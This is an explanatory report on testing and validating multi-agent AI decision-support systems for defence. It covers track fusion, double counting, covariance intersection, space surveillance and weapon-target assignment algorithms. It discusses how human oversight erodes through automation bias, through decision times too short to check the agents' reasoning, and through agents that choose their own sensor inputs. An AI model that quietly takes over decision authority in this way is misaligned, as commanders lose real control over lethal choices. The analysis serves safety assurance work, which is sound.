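# Validating multi-agent AI systems for safety-critical defence decision support

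## Multi-agent decision support and what it means to validate it

Multi-agent decision support is software in which several AI agents share the work of monitoring a situation and advising the person who must act on it. In defence, that person is a commander or watch officer, and the advice often concerns something that may be about to attack. Armed forces are now buying such systems with public promises of rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) doubt that established test methods can fulfil those promises, because of how these systems work and what validation requires of a tester.

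### Agents, orchestrators and the shared picture

An agent is a software component that takes in information and acts towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. An operator sets the goal, such as keeping the list of nearby aircraft current, and the agent chooses the actions. Richard and colleagues take four features of agency from a 1995 definition by Wooldridge and Jennings: the system runs without direct human intervention, responds to changes around it, takes initiative towards its goal, and communicates with people or other systems. Agency comes in degrees, and a thermostat is at the bottom of the scale because, although it runs by itself and responds to the room, it takes no initiative and does not communicate with other machines.

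The definition does not specify how an agent works internally, which matters a great deal for testing. Some agents follow rules that programmers wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes these as "procedural AI" and treats them as ordinary software that can be tested with ordinary software methods. Other agents use machine learning, in which developers train a model on many examples instead of writing its rules. The resulting model can have billions of internal parameters with no plain interpretation, and a small change in the input may change the output substantially. The newest agents are built around a large language model, a machine-learning model that produces text in response to text. Engineers add a memory, a set of tools the model can call (such as a database search or a radar query) and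 a loop that feeds each result back to the model as input for the next step.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that use one another's outputs or whose actions affect one another. Many include an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their answers. In conventional software, engineers fix in advance the format of the data that components exchange. Language-model agents often send each other messages in ordinary English, which the receiving agent has to interpret.

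These systems support command and control, which is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, such as protecting the supply ship and not firing on anything unidentified. Control adjusts the conditions as events unfold, for instance by moving an escort from one side of the formation to the other. Both depend on knowing what is in the area. The system keeps a track for each object its sensors detect, which is a running record of the object's position, motion and identity. The tracks and related information that all participants should share make up the common operating picture. Staff officers, or now agents, use that picture to draw up courses of action, which are options for the commander, each with its own steps, resources and timing. The software counts as decision support as long as it only informs or recommends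 and a person keeps the authority to decide.

### An invented task group

In this invented example, three ships sail together and share radar data. Ships A and B are escorts armed with interceptors (missiles that shoot down other missiles), and ship C carries supplies. Five agents advise one watch officer aboard ship A.

Ship C's radar picks up something low over the water, and a moment later ship A's radar picks up something at a slightly different position. The fusion agent attributes both detections to one object and opens a single track. The identification agent compares the track with transponder signals and known flight paths and labels it a probable missile. The threat-ranking agent ranks it above a slow drone farther out. The interceptor-allocation agent, which keeps count of the interceptors each escort has left, proposes two from ship B. The orchestrator combines these answers and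 shows the officer a recommended course of action and one alternative, which is to hold fire for a few seconds and let ship A take the shot. The officer can approve either option, refuse both, ask for more information or do something else.

The officer has little time to decide. Suppose, for illustration, that the radars first detect the missile at 30 kilometres and it flies at 300 metres a second, so it arrives in 100 seconds. If the agents need 20 seconds to settle the track and prepare a recommendation, and the interceptors must leave ship B at least 40 seconds before impact, the officer has 40 seconds to decide. If three missiles arrive together, the officer has about 13 seconds for each.

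### Why advice can be safety-critical

A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill people. Software that only makes recommendations can meet this definition, even though a person decides whether to act on the advice. The Pentagon emphasises this human role in presenting its Agent Network. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, commanders stay in charge of every decision.

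A human approver offers some protection. An officer who knows that an airliner crosses the area every evening may refuse a recommendation that treats it as hostile. But the officer relies on a picture that the agents produced. If the fusion agent merges two missiles into one track, the officer will approve a sensible response to one missile, and checking the recommendation carefully will not reveal the other. Richard and colleagues make a related point about agents that choose which sensors to query. That choice determines what the commander can know, so the software makes part of the decision before anyone sees a recommendation, often without anyone in the organisation having chosen to delegate it.

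Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The Department of Defense uses the term more broadly, for consistently overestimating or underestimating an automated system's dependability. Approval rates rise when a system improves, but also when approving becomes routine, so a 99 per cent approval rate is equally consistent with an excellent system and an inattentive officer. Once officers approve nearly everything, the system in effect has the authority to decide. Richard and colleagues want testers to count refusals and record the officers' reasons for them.

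Validation must therefore include the officer. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls such an arrangement a joint cognitive system, in which neither the human nor the machine could achieve the result alone. The report describes this as the hardest category of AI to test, because mismatches between human and computer abilities are subtle and difficult to anticipate or simulate. It also says users can be expected to judge any AI capability against what they had before. For the task group, that means comparing how well the officer does the job with five agents and how well an officer does it with a human staff, which also makes mistakes.

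### Meeting the specification and being fit for use

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, while validating it means checking that it is fit for its intended use in its real setting. The formal definitions that the Department of Defense reproduces make the same distinction for models and simulations. Developers verify a simulation against their own description of it and validate it against the real world for a specific intended use. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently, which causes confusion. Their "validation data" are examples they hold back to check and adjust a model during training. A model can score well on those examples before anyone has checked whether it would help a watch officer.

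The gap between the two checks can be large. The P-8A Poseidon is a US Navy patrol aircraft whose primary job is to find and sink submarines. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) examined its requirements in the *FY 2013 Annual Report*. The key requirements covered areas such as reliability, self-protection, radios, and carrying weapons and sonobuoys (floating listening devices) over set distances, but none directly measured success against a submarine. The director wrote that, in the extreme case, a contractor could deliver an aircraft that met every key performance requirement but had no mission capability.

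The real aircraft was much better than the one in the thought experiment. DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft* reported that its flight performance met or exceeded the requirements, but did not find it effective for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. DOT&E later judged that a set of upgrades had added effective new capabilities, and in 2018 it removed the aircraft from formal operational test oversight. The test results give some practical support to the thought experiment's logical point that a specification lists the properties somebody thought necessary, which may not be sufficient for the job.

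The director's second complaint, which bears even more directly on decision support, was that requirements often name a narrow set of conditions and the armed forces then use the system in others. DOT&E has elsewhere traced shortfalls found in operational testing to the way soldiers actually used the equipment. Suppose the navy in the example requires the identification agent to label 95 per cent of recorded contacts correctly within five seconds. The agent passes, so the developers have verified it. The task group still cannot rely on the system, because the recordings contain no small drones and the orchestrator holds each label back until all five agents have finished, so the officer receives it too late to act.

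Armed forces spread these checks over two broad phases. The National Academies describe developmental testing as running from single components through simulation to engineering tests of the system, and as the first chance to measure the system's performance against its criteria. Operational testing puts the fully integrated system into a realistic environment, perhaps for the first and only time before it enters service. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users in mind rather than the developer's engineers. Most verification happens in the developmental phase. Operational testing comes closest to validation, though it too covers only the conditions that the testers managed to stage.

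Testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system are separate acts, usually carried out by different people. Testers collect data on how the system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluators judge those data against stated criteria. An authority, normally outside the test organisation, weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule when deciding whether to field the system. For example, if testers stage 200 mock raids and the agents mislabel nine contacts, the evaluators judge whether nine is too many. An admiral may then field the system despite a poor evaluation because the ships sail next week and the existing equipment is worse. The *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016) from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University describes this separation for major weapons programmes. Before production goes beyond its initial low rate, the test director must report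 to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective, suitable and survivable, but others decide whether to proceed.

### Four difficulties

All of this applies to aircraft and radios as much as to AI. According to Richard and colleagues, teams of agents differ because they strain four assumptions that test methods make about the test article, the exact version and configuration under test. These assumptions are specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability, and the task group has difficulty with each.

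The system's behaviour is hard to specify in advance because nobody can list every combination of contacts, ship positions and remaining interceptors, and the agents add more variation by choosing which radars to query. A tester who samples recommendations by category may treat two escort moves as equivalent, even though one is routine and the other leaves a ship unprotected just before a raid.

The system also changes after testing. During one watch, an identification agent with a memory might store the conclusion that small craft to the north are fishing boats, and the next officer receives it mixed in with the observations. The agent now behaves differently than it did in testing, but nothing prompts a retest because the software version is the same.

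Evidence that each agent works well alone may not show that the five work well together. The threat-ranking agent can correctly identify which missile matters most, and the allocation agent can pick the best escort for the positions it has, but the escort's interceptors can still be unable to reach the missile because those positions are a minute old. An error can also look more certain as it passes between agents, as when one agent's "possibly hostile" reaches the officer as "hostile".

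Finally, the officer may be unable to supervise the agents. Thirteen seconds is too short to work out why five agents agreed, and the number of recommendations depends on how fast the agents produce them rather than on how many the officer can read. Having an officer present with a button to refuse recommendations is not enough to give that officer control.

These difficulties have so far been inferred rather than observed. Richard and colleagues compared the properties of agents with 240 documented test practices, used a dozen interviews for context, and state that they ran no empirical tests. They also excluded rule-based software and older machine learning, so their argument applies most strongly to agents built around language models and may apply only in part to a task group whose fusion agent is a conventional tracking program.

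Several kinds of evidence help show how serious the difficulties are and what would overcome them. Mathematical argument can set limits on what testing could ever establish. Formal proof can settle whether a stated rule always holds, if someone has described the component and its surroundings exactly. Simulation lets testers run thousands of raids that no navy could stage at sea, and controlled experiments vary one factor at a time, such as the number of agents or the way they exchange messages. Trials with operators measure the watch officer as well as the system. Operational records show what happened with real crews and real missiles, although such events are few and investigators usually reconstruct them afterwards. Documentary review covers what official rules require of a developer, including the assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is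 acceptable for a stated use.

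## How surveillance agents build a shared picture

Before agents can recommend anything, they must establish how many objects are present, what each one is and where it is heading. No sensor supplies this directly. A radar measures an echo's range and bearing with some error, and the agents must combine thousands of such reports into one list of objects that every ship can use.

### From sensor report to common operating picture

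When ship C's radar in the invented task group picks up the missile, the fusion agent converts the reported range and bearing into coordinates that all three ships share, and corrects for the time of the measurement. If the ships' clocks disagree by half a second, the calculated position of a missile flying at 300 metres a second will be off by 150 metres.

The agent then predicts where each existing track should be at the time of the report. It draws a region called a gate around each prediction, and a report that falls inside the gate is a candidate for that track. A report outside every gate may come from a new object, or from a wave or a flock of birds, so the agent opens a tentative track and confirms it only if later reports fit. After matching a report to a track, the agent averages the predicted and measured positions, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. Variance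 is the average squared error, so an estimate with a variance of 4 square kilometres is typically off by about 2 kilometres. The agent also deletes tracks that no sensor has updated for a while.

Each ship now has its own list of tracks. To make a common operating picture, the agents must work out which of ship A's and ship B's tracks refer to the same object, merge them and distribute the result. They usually exchange summaries, because raw radar data would overload the links. The drones in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), for example, each track a target's position and velocity but send one another only the position and its uncertainty. The receiving drone checks that two estimates belong to the same target before it merges them.

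### Central, hierarchical and distributed fusion

In central fusion, ships B and C send every radar report to one fusion agent aboard ship A. Because that agent has every report and its source, it can use each report exactly once. In principle, no other arrangement gets a more accurate picture from the same reports. However, central fusion needs a lot of bandwidth and depends on one ship. If the link to ship C drops, ship A stops receiving C's detections and ship C stops receiving the shared picture. The last picture C received is soon out of date, because the missile covers 3 kilometres in ten seconds. If ship A is hit, every ship loses the shared picture.

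In hierarchical fusion, each ship builds tracks from its own sensors and sends only those tracks to ship A, which merges them and sends the result back. A ship that loses its link keeps a local picture. But ship A now receives estimates without the reports behind them, and ship B may fold the merged track into its own and send it up again as though it were new. If ship A is lost, the group still has no shared picture until another ship takes over the merging.

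Fully distributed fusion has no central node, and each ship merges tracks with whichever ships it can reach. If any one ship is lost, the others keep working. A broken link can split a larger group into smaller ones, each with a plausible picture, and two of these groups may give the same aircraft different track numbers or identities. When the link returns, the groups have to reconcile these differences, and a report from ship C may reach ship A twice, once directly and once inside a track from ship B.

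Wang (2026) rates a similar choice for space systems in *On-Orbit Space AI*, a survey of methods for satellites that work together. Wang rates centralised processing on the ground low for both resilience and difficulty of verification, and a constellation of autonomous agents "very high" for both. These ratings are one reviewer's qualitative judgements, but simple counting supports them. Three ships have three links, which gives eight combinations of working and broken links. Ten ships have 45 links and about 35 trillion combinations, and in a distributed system each combination can produce a different set of pictures.

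### Counting one report twice

Suppose ship C's radar reports a distant contact with an error variance of 4 square kilometres and relays the report to ships A and B. Both now hold an estimate with variance 4, and they compare notes. If ship A's fusion agent treats ship B's estimate as independent evidence, it adds the two precisions (precision is one divided by variance):

1/P = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P = 2

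The true variance is still 4, because there was only one radar report. If both ships adopt the merged estimate and keep exchanging it, the claimed variance falls to 1 and then to 0.5, without any new observation of the contact. The field's name for this is "data incest" (Wang).

Relaying is the most obvious cause of shared errors, but estimates also share errors when two agents start from the same prior information or map, or use the same model of how targets move. Two ships with separate radars can therefore double-count to some degree if both predict the target's path with the same wrong assumption. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists several such causes and notes that engineers often do not know how strongly two streams are correlated.

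Overconfidence also causes errors in the track list, because the fusion agent uses the claimed variance to set the size of its gates. Suppose the claimed variance has shrunk to 0.5 while the true variance is 4, and a better sensor with variance 0.25 now reports the contact. A gate of three standard deviations would extend 2.6 kilometres from the predicted position. If the errors follow a bell curve, a correct report would fall outside that gate about one time in five, compared with about one time in 370 if the claimed variance were correct. Each time this happens, the agent may open a second track, and the officer would see two contacts instead of one.

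### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection is a method for merging two estimates when nobody knows how far their errors overlap. Call the two positions x₁ and x₂ and their variances P₁ and P₂, and choose a weight w between 0 and 1. The merged variance P and position x are:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P × [w·x₁/P₁ + (1 − w)·x₂/P₂]

For the two ships, 1/P = w/4 + (1 − w)/4 = 1/4, so P = 4 for any weight w. The formula gives the correct answer because the weights add up to one, so a report in both estimates counts once in total. For positions in two or three dimensions, matrices replace the variances and matrix inversion replaces division, but the structure stays the same.

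This caution is a drawback when the sources really are independent. If ships A and B had each used their own radar, the average of their position estimates would have a true variance of 2, but covariance intersection would still report 4. With equal weights, the position itself would be as accurate as possible, but the reported typical error would be 41 per cent too large, and the agents might lose seconds on another look they did not need. When one source is more accurate than the other, the combined position is also less accurate than it could be. With variances of 1 and 4 in one dimension, the formula gives its lowest variance, 1, by using only the better estimate, whereas combining the two as independent sources would give 0.8.

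In two dimensions, covariance intersection can still reduce overall uncertainty. If ship A's estimate has variance 1 east to west and 9 north to south, and ship B's has the reverse, the method with equal weights gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. Treating the estimates as independent would give 0.9. *State Estimation* (2026) says the method is pessimistic because it treats all sources as totally correlated and so cannot use independent information.

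*Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) concludes that covariance intersection is optimal for conservative fusion, which never understates the uncertainty. If so, greater precision requires knowing more about the correlation, and *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) treats the lost precision as a reason to measure the correlation instead of only bounding it. Engineers can also use partial knowledge of the correlation through split covariance intersection, which *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) examines. This method divides each error into a part known to be independent and a part that may be shared, and treats only the shared part conservatively. If half of each ship's variance of 4 comes from a common source, the split method with equal weights reports 3, which is exactly right when the common part is identical for both ships.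 Agents can also send only what each new measurement added to their prediction, because those additions overlap less than whole tracks do.

For validation, the important limit is that the merged estimate is guaranteed to be conservative only if each input is already conservative, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states. If a radar's real variance is 4 and its software reports 1, covariance intersection carries that understatement into the merged estimate. It also doesn't prevent the tracks of two different missiles from being merged. And it works on numbers, whereas a language-model agent may report an identity in words. If two agents read the same transponder record and both write "likely hostile", the same evidence is counted twice, and their messages contain no variance for a formula to correct. Designers would have to make each message list the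 evidence behind it.

### Choosing where to look next

Sensors cannot look everywhere at once, so agents also decide where to point them, which is called sensor tasking. A common approach is to estimate how much each possible look would reduce uncertainty and multiply that by the target's importance. Suppose a freighter's track has variance 9, a probable missile's has variance 4, and the next radar look has an error variance of 1. Looking at the freighter would cut its variance from 9 to 0.9, a gain of 8.1, while looking at the probable missile would cut its variance from 4 to 0.8, a gain of 3.2. If the probable missile counts three times as much as the freighter, it scores 9.6 against the freighter's 8.1, so the radar looks at the probable missile.

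Double counting can reverse this choice. If the ships have exchanged the same missile report until its claimed variance is 0.5, another look appears to gain only 0.17, or 0.5 after tripling, so the agent points the radar at the freighter. An undetected boat also has no track, so there is no variance to reduce by searching for it. Unless designers reward the agent separately for searching, it will keep refining existing tracks.

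When several platforms could make the same observation, they can hold an auction. Each platform bids based on the time and energy the observation would take and the tasks it would miss, and the best bid wins. Wang considers auctions attractive for satellite operations because they need few messages and operators can audit the decision. Developers can also train policies with a view of the whole system, then run them on each satellite using its local information. According to Wang's review, these learned policies do well in simulation but still need robustness to delayed messages.

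An agent that chooses its own inputs also affects the standard by which testers judge it. Suppose an agent tracks eight of ten vessels and misses two in a northern sector that it rarely queries. Its picture is complete when measured against the gaps it has identified, but it includes only 80 per cent of the vessels. Richard and colleagues describe this problem for an agent that maintains a maritime picture, and add that the agent's choices also make experiments harder to interpret. If testers add heavy rain and the agent responds by querying sonar instead of airborne radar, both the conditions and the inputs have changed, and either could cause a drop in completeness.

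Testers can partly separate the two causes by running the same scenario twice, once with the agent choosing its own queries and once with a fixed schedule of queries. They also need at least one sensor that the agent cannot steer, to cover areas the agent had no reason to search.

### Surveillance in orbit

All of this is harder in space surveillance because observations are sparse. A ship's radar refreshes a contact every few seconds, but a ground station can observe a low satellite for only minutes as it passes overhead. Between passes, agents predict the satellite's orbit from its last known one, a method called propagation. These predictions work well until the satellite fires its engine. In low orbit, a burn that changes the satellite's speed by only 0.1 metres a second shifts it about 26 kilometres along its path within a day. When the next observation does not fit the prediction, the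 agents must decide whether the satellite manoeuvred, the sensor made an error or the observation belongs to another object.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent description of an agent system for this work. The paper comes from staff at MSBAI, a Los Angeles firm that owns the software and uses it in its space-operations service, OrbitGuard, so the firm has a product to promote. One agent retrieves orbital data, another assembles each object's history, others predict future behaviour and look for manoeuvres, a conjunction agent looks for close approaches, and a reporting agent prepares alerts. Learned models may propose and rank, but the system calculates miss distances and collision probabilities from orbital physics, and an operator must approve any avoidance manoeuvre. Language models have no part in those decisions.

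Close-approach screening shows why the division of labour is useful. The public catalogue holds about 34,420 objects, of which some 15,879 are active satellites, and checking each active satellite against everything else means roughly 500 million pairs. GURU's design narrows them in five stages:

| Stage | What the agents do | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flag objects that behave unusually | Running |
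| 1 | Discard pairs whose altitudes or orbital paths never bring them close | Running |
| 2 | Propagate each remaining object once over seven days and store the result | Running |
| 3 | Calculate the moment of closest approach, miss distance and collision probability | In refinement |
| 4 | Combine the evidence into one ranked list of alerts | Designed only |

Thus, nobody has yet built the stage that would produce the list for an operator to act on. Grosvenor and colleagues nevertheless place space surveillance in their top category of evidence, "end-to-end".

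The company tested parts of the chain separately. For manoeuvre detection it used public catalogue histories of 14,710 objects, and a simple boundary separated manoeuvres from ordinary motion with a score near 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A separate classifier, trained on 200,396 simulated records, scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on each type of manoeuvre. The company also checked its simulator against 1,626 historical manoeuvres by 19 real satellites, though only 607 had tracking data to compare with. The median error was 1.7 to 1.9 kilometres for routine small burns in low orbit. About a third of manoeuvres with several burns failed the check, against about one in twenty with a single burn, which matters because a satellite trying to conceal its intentions might well prefer several burns.

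The weakest result is for the learned model that recognises dangerous approaches. Grosvenor and colleagues started from 3,898 reportable events in the public record and generated more examples using the same official reporting criteria. The model's F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.628. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the model would miss about 37 of every 100 reportable approaches, and about 37 of every 100 alarms would be false. In the abstract, the researchers present this as the highest score of five methods. In the limitations section, they acknowledge that the scores are modest and that the leading methods differ by no more than the variation between training runs. A fine-tuned language model with about a billion parameters, very small by current standards, scored 0.622. The comparison therefore gives little support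 to the paper's broader case against language models in such roles.

GURU also repeats each detection about 30 times with slightly altered measurements and shows the operator how often the result changes. This helps identify borderline alerts, but a stable alert can still be wrong. All these results come from the developer, so they show that several components work on the developer's data but do not yet justify relying on the assembled service.

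Some designers want to move the agents onto the satellites so that they don't have to wait for a ground station. Wang's survey, a literature review with no experiments, describes the constraints the agents would face there. Satellites can communicate only while they are in view of each other, so they may have time for just a few exchanges before the link closes. Power and computing capacity are limited. Radiation can flip bits in memory and corrupt a track without any visible fault, and the receiving agent must then distinguish a message that is only late from one that is unsafe to use. Wang recommends covariance intersection for merging tracks whose overlap is unknown, and suggests that agents use local information when they can no longer rely on their neighbours.

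Wang regards verification and validation as the clearest obstacle to deployment, ahead of the algorithms' ability. Public benchmarks mostly test single tasks such as classifying satellite images, and Wang found no unified benchmark that combines changing links, limited onboard computing and realistic operating constraints. NASA has tried some onboard coordination in flight with its Starling satellites, but most of the methods Wang reviews still lack a common test for comparing them.

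### Measuring the quality of a picture

Richard and colleagues judge information quality by the accuracy, completeness and relevance of the picture, which is too broad to score a list of tracks. Testers need to count specific errors. Suppose an exercise has 20 real objects, and at a chosen moment ship A's screen shows 22 tracks:

| Measure | Question for the tester | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
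| Completeness | How many real objects have at least one track? | 18 of 20, or 90 per cent |
| Duplicate tracks | How many extra tracks follow an object that already has one? | 2 |
| Spurious tracks | How many tracks follow nothing real? | 2 |
| Correct identity | How many tracked objects have the right label? | 15 of 18, or 83 per cent |
| Continuity | For how much of a ten-minute run does an object keep one unbroken track? | 8 minutes on average |
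| Agreement between nodes | How many of ship A's tracked objects have the same position and label on ship B? | 16 of 18, or 89 per cent |

No single figure is enough, because a developer can improve one at the expense of another. Accepting fainter echoes raises completeness but also adds spurious tracks. Loosening the criteria for merging tracks removes duplicates but may also combine two missiles into one track. Averages over a whole exercise can hide a brief failure at the worst moment, such as a track swapping numbers with its neighbour just as the officer asks about it. Confusion over track numbers was part of the 1988 case in which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

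Agreement is the easiest measure to misread, because ships that copy one another's tracks will agree almost perfectly, even on their mistakes. Counting the same data more than once also inflates their confidence. High agreement is good evidence that the data links work, but it is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the ships had separate sources.

All the measures except agreement require ground truth, an independent record of what was there. In an exercise, testers can put satellite-navigation recorders on friendly ships, aircraft and target drones. The scorer must still decide how close a track has to be to count as following an object, and a looser limit improves the score without any change in the system. In operations, hostile objects carry no recorders, so investigators may have to use the system's own logs, which will omit any object that every agent missed.

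Orbital data have the same problem, and GURU's developers measured it. They took the true path of each satellite from the public catalogue, whose entries have errors of about a kilometre. An agreement of 1.7 kilometres is therefore close to the best these data can confirm, and they cannot prove accuracy to within 100 metres. The satellites in the comparison also belong to agencies that publish their manoeuvres, which an adversary will not do. The labels for dangerous approaches record whether an event met official reporting criteria, so a high score would show agreement with those criteria, not with the actual danger.

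One useful check works without ground truth. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends comparing each new measurement with the track's prediction and checking whether the differences are as large as the stated variance implies. If a track has a stated variance of 0.5 and the measurements repeatedly differ from its predictions by 2 kilometres, the agents have overlooked a shared source, a timing error or a bad model of the sensor. Operators could run this check continuously at sea or in orbit. It covers only objects that already have tracks and that the agents chose to observe again, so it cannot reveal the two vessels in the northern sector.

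## How agents coordinate defensive decisions

Once the ships share a picture, their agents have to decide which interceptor should go to which threat. Each escort could choose for itself, but individually sensible choices can add up to a poor defence. Some designers write the problem as a formula that the agents solve together, some train the agents in simulation until they coordinate, and others put language-model agents under an orchestrator and let them work it out in words. Most of the published work consists of proposals and simulations. The Pentagon is buying at least one such system but has released few details of how it works.

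### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers call this decision the weapon-target assignment problem, and have worked on it since Alan Manne set it out in 1958. Every threat has a value, which stands for the harm it would do if it got through, and every interceptor has some probability of destroying each threat. A threat gets through only if all the interceptors sent against it miss, so the aim is to minimise

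expected loss = Σⱼ vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

where vⱼ is the value of threat j, pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor i destroys it, and the product covers only the interceptors assigned to that threat. No interceptor can go to more than one threat.

Suppose two missiles approach the invented task group, one worth 10 and the other worth 6. Ships A and B have one interceptor each, and either interceptor would destroy either missile with probability 0.8.

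| Assignment | Loss from the threat worth 10 | Loss from the threat worth 6 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor for each threat | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Both at the threat worth 10 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Both at the threat worth 6 | 10 | 6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 | 10.24 |

An allocation agent choosing alone fires at the greater threat, because that reduces the expected loss by 8, compared with 4.8 for the lesser threat. If the other ship's agent reasons the same way, both interceptors go to the same missile, and the expected loss is 6.4 instead of the 3.2 it would be if they went to different missiles. The second interceptor reduces the loss by only 1.6, because the first has already cut the expected loss from that missile to 2. Testing either agent by itself would show that it chose correctly.

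A rule of one interceptor per threat would fix this case but make others worse. If the second missile had a value of 1, sending both interceptors at the first would give an expected loss of 1.4, against 2.2 for splitting them. Sending both at the first is better whenever the second missile's value is below 2, so whoever sets the values strongly influences which option the officer sees as best.

Older agents illustrate where such values come from. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) describes an air-defence agent that rates each threat by its range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, type and apparent intent. These inputs give 1,215 possible rules. Das wrote a small set from expert intuition, tuned it in simulation and used software to interpolate the rest. The system ran without human intervention, and in 500 simulated runs its radar agent never pursued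 conflicting plans. This is evidence that the radar agent followed its programmed logic, but it doesn't show that the threat ratings were right.

The success probabilities are estimates too, and multiplying the miss probabilities is correct only if interceptors fail independently. If one decoy would fool both interceptors, a second shot leaves the missile's chance of getting through at 0.2 instead of cutting it to 0.04. Many versions of the problem also subtract a penalty for each interceptor used. If that penalty is 5 in the example, the optimal plan leaves out the shot at the lesser missile, because it would gain only 4.8. A commander might well object, but the objection would be to the size of the penalty, which somebody probably chose months earlier.

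### Auctions and marginal returns

Ten interceptors can be assigned to ten threats in about 26 billion ways, since each interceptor can take any threat or stay in its launcher. Finding the best assignment is computationally hard in general. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) reviews the usual ways of making the problem manageable. The Hungarian algorithm scores each pairing of interceptor and threat and quickly finds the one-to-one matching with the best total. It treats the pairings as independent, so it cannot account for a second interceptor adding less than the first against the same threat. Mixed-integer programming can include hard limits such as launcher capacity and timing, but its computing time grows rapidly with the size of the problem. Both methods need all the data in one place, or identical copies of it on every ship.

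Auctions let agents divide up threats without a central computer. Each agent bids for threats, and in the standard version only one agent can win each threat. This rule works for delivering parcels but is too restrictive when defenders should fire two interceptors at an important missile. Auctions can also settle which platform makes an observation.

*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an auction without that restriction. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group funded the work and employs two of its four authors. Each agent calculates the marginal return of every single change it could make, which is how much that change alone would reduce the expected loss plus the cost of the interceptors used. It sends these to the other agents as a list of bids. Every agent then merges all the lists and sorts the bids by marginal return. It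 accepts the top bid, deletes every remaining bid that involves the same interceptor or the same threat, and repeats these two steps until no bids remain. The agents may then start another round.

In the example, each ship bids 8 for the greater threat and 4.8 for the lesser. The agents accept ship A's bid of 8 and delete ship B's bid for the same missile, which leaves ship B with the lesser threat. The two accepted bids reduce the total loss by 12.8, from 16 if neither ship acted to 3.2. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the returns of non-conflicting bids always add up in this way, because the total loss is a sum with one term per threat and non-conflicting bids alter different terms. Without the deletion step, the agents could have accepted both bids of 8 and predicted a reduction of 16, when the true reduction would have been 9.6.

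The proof guarantees correct bookkeeping, but not the best plan. The algorithm stops when changing any one assignment wouldn't help, even if changing two together would. Suppose ship A's interceptor has a 0.9 chance of stopping a threat worth 10 and a 0.8 chance of stopping one worth 6, while ship B's has chances of 0.8 and 0.5. Ship A makes the highest bid, 9 for the greater threat, so ship B gets the lesser one and the expected loss is 4. Swapping the two interceptors would reduce the loss to 3.2, but reassigning either one alone would increase it, so the agents keep their original assignments.

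In simulation, the method nevertheless did well on typical cases. Mammadov and colleagues generated 100 random problems with up to 30 targets, 15 agents and 10 weapons per agent, and compared their method with a standard auction and with GRAPE, a game-theory method that accepts changes from one agent at a time. Their method had the best median result after the first round of messages, and in most scenarios it achieved in one round what the others only approached after three to six. On another 100 problems, small enough to check every assignment, it came very close to the optimum within one or two rounds. Using fewer rounds matters because messages take time and radio transmissions can reveal a ship's position.

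The margin over the standard auction is weak evidence for the method because, as the researchers acknowledge, that auction cannot assign two weapons to one target. GRAPE is a fairer comparison. The researchers excluded another recent auction method partly because it needs synchronised rounds, which they consider fragile when links are intermittent. Yet in their own method, no agent starts resolving bids until it has received every agent's list, so one failed radio could hold up the whole group. They also assume that no agent knows how many others there are, so it is unclear how an agent could tell when it has every list.

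The reported simulations had no dropped links and used static problems, with fixed probabilities and no movement. Mammadov and colleagues leave changing problems to future work, but in a real raid the problem changes while the agents are still bidding.

Tied bids could also put the task group back at a loss of 6.4. The published pseudocode sorts bids by marginal return alone, and identical interceptors will often produce identical bids. If ships A and B each break a tie in their own favour, both will fire at the greater threat. Designers would need to add a shared rule for ties. Random test problems are unlikely to expose this flaw, because their bids almost never tie.

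The other problem is that the method assumes the agents' shared list of target identities and values is correct. If the fusion agents have opened two tracks for the missile worth 10, the allocation agents receive a list of three threats, worth 10, 10 and 6. They send one interceptor to each of the first two, so both interceptors go to the same missile. The allocation agents followed the algorithm exactly, so only a test that included the fusion agents would reveal the fault.

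### Learning to coordinate

With reinforcement learning, agents learn through practice instead of using the formula. Developers build a simulator, let the agents fight a very large number of raids in it, and adjust each agent's policy (its rule for turning what it observes into an action) so that choices followed by good results become more likely. For the two escorts, the reward after each raid could be the negative of the loss.

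Training several agents together is harder than training one. Ship A's behaviour keeps changing while ship B's agent is learning, and when both receive the same reward, it is unclear whose choice earned it. A common remedy is central training with separate execution, as in the satellite policies that Wang reviewed. During training, an additional model receives the positions and choices of all the ships and estimates how good their joint decision was. It can learn that ship B's shot at the greater threat improved the outcome by 1.6, when a shot at the lesser threat would have improved it by 4.8. Developers use that difference to correct ship B's policy. They discard the additional model after training, and the ships may not need to exchange bids, which is useful when the radio links fail.

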